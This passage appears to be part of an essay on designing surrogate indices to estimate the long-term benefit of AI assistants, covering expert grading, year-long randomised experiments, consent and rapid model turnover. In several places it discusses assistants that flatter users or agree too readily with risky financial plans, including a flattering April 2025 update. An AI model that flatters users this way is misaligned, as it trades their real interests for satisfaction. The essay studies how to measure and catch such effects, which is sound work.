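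Whether people followed the advice looks like the weakest of these measurements on its own. Most people in the British advice trial said they had followed the advice, yet the trial found no lasting benefit over chatting about a hobby.

The company could add expert grades of the conversation to the index. Flattery raises satisfaction directly, but it shouldn't raise the grade given by an expert who is checking whether the assistant asked about a restaurant's business plan. The data would determine how much weight the grades get, so grades that don't predict later outcomes would get little.

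*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that researchers say in advance what would count as a harmful change and why, and warns that no single score can determine what is in a user's interests. This is a reason to report debts, health and relationships separately even if the company also combines them, because an assistant that makes people richer but lonelier could still score well on a combined index.

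### Where the past data would come from

The job-training researchers had nine years of employment records, but a company with no records of long-term benefit can't complete the first step of the method, however good its early measurements are.

A company could survey ordinary users now and again a year later, then learn which early answers predict a good result. This is relatively cheap, but it doesn't show what caused the result. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, while the chatbot versions researchers assigned at random made no significant difference. An index based on the first finding would mark down any update that increased use, even if heavier users had worse outcomes only because unhappy people talk to chatbots more.

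Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which researchers compared the true long-term effects with estimates from data on users' ordinary behaviour. The estimates were often biased despite elaborate statistical corrections, and some had the wrong sign. Workshop participants generally agreed that learning surrogates from experiments is better, though few companies have run enough long ones. To learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many experiments as the index has surrogates.

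A company can use even one long experiment to check an index. Suppose it recruits volunteers who want advice about debt, randomly assigns half to the usual assistant and half to one that challenges their plans more, and keeps each person on the same version for a year. It asks about progress and regret after one month and about debts after twelve. It can then run the test that Athey and colleagues ran in Riverside. If people with the same starting debts and the same one-month answers have different debts at twelve months depending on which assistant they used, the one-month answers don't capture an important part of the assistant's effect on debt.

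Early measurements will probably miss something, because the assistant keeps giving advice after the first month. A short job-training course might have most of its effect early, but an assistant that is too agreeable in March will also be too agreeable in October, when the user asks about a second loan. Measurements from April can't reflect that conversation. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes like this among the field's unsolved problems, because they violate the surrogacy assumption.

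The company also couldn't easily learn about the worst updates this way. Companies tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so year-long experiments mostly test milder changes. For example, nobody has a year of data on how OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update affected people.

### Consent, privacy and keeping people on one version

Keeping people on one version for a year denies them improvements that other users get. A company should still fix security and safety problems for everyone in the study, and end the study if one version is clearly harming people. It could also reduce the number of improvements participants miss by freezing only the feature under study, such as how readily the assistant disagrees, and updating the rest.

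Volunteers must know that the company will link their conversations to later events in their lives, which is more intrusive than collecting a thumbs-up. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, the researchers had ethics board approval, asked for consent before each of the two surveys, and kept the data on secure servers only they could access. A company could ask an outside research group to do the same and to share only the average results for each version. This would also reassure users who are willing to report a debt but don't want the company that shows them ads to know about it.

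The other people in users' lives haven't agreed to take part in research. A user's conversation about whether their sister is plotting to take an inheritance contains a lot of information about her, and asking for her side would reveal that the conversation happened. Researchers could instead ask the user how often the two still speak, which is less reliable but doesn't expose anyone.

The company would also need to contact people who have stopped using its product, because questions inside the app would never reach them.

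Volunteers may also differ from other users, which raises the comparability problem again. People who agree to report their debts every year may be unusually organised, so their progress after one month might predict later success better than other users' progress does. Short A/B tests, meanwhile, over-represent the most active users. An index fitted to data from organised volunteers would then be used to predict results for heavy users, and a company could correct for this only if it had recorded the relevant user characteristics.

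### Seven weeks at the top

AI models change much faster than people's lives do. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single measure of capability. Its analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026, found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the model in first place has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks.

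The table compares that figure with how long some of the measurements take.

| Measurement | Time needed | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week A/B test | 2 weeks | 0.3 |
| Regret after one month | About 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| Netflix's full test | 9 weeks | 1.3 |
| Year-long comparison group | 52 weeks | 7 |
| The friend's restaurant, or six quarters of GAIN data | 78 weeks | 11 |
| GAIN's full results | 9 years | 67 |

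This comparison is rough. The lead passes between companies, so seven weeks isn't how often any one of them releases a model, and people keep using a model after it loses first place. But a company that waited a year for evidence about a model would probably get that evidence after most users had moved to another one.

With surrogates, a company could give a new version to some users, ask them about regret a month later, and have an estimate of the version's long-term benefit in about six weeks. But the formula for the estimate would come from data on people who had used models at least a year older.

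Whether an old formula still predicts long-term effects depends on which early measurements it uses. Someone who has missed two loan payments after a month is likely to be in financial trouble after a year, whichever assistant advised them, and that relation should change slowly. The relation between satisfaction and benefit depends on why users rate the assistant highly, and a single update that makes it more flattering can reverse that relation. A company that releases models often should therefore prefer surrogates that describe the user's life, though these are harder to collect, over surrogates that describe the conversation.

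It could also study a lasting policy instead of a particular model. For example, it could randomly choose some volunteers to have an assistant that always questions risky financial plans, and apply the same instruction to each new model they receive during the year. The result would be an average over several models, which is less precise but more likely to apply to the next one.

If the company started a new group of volunteers every three months, it could check its index against new results every quarter after the first year. Each check would cover models that were new a year earlier, so the company would still have to decide whether its next model was similar enough for the results to apply.
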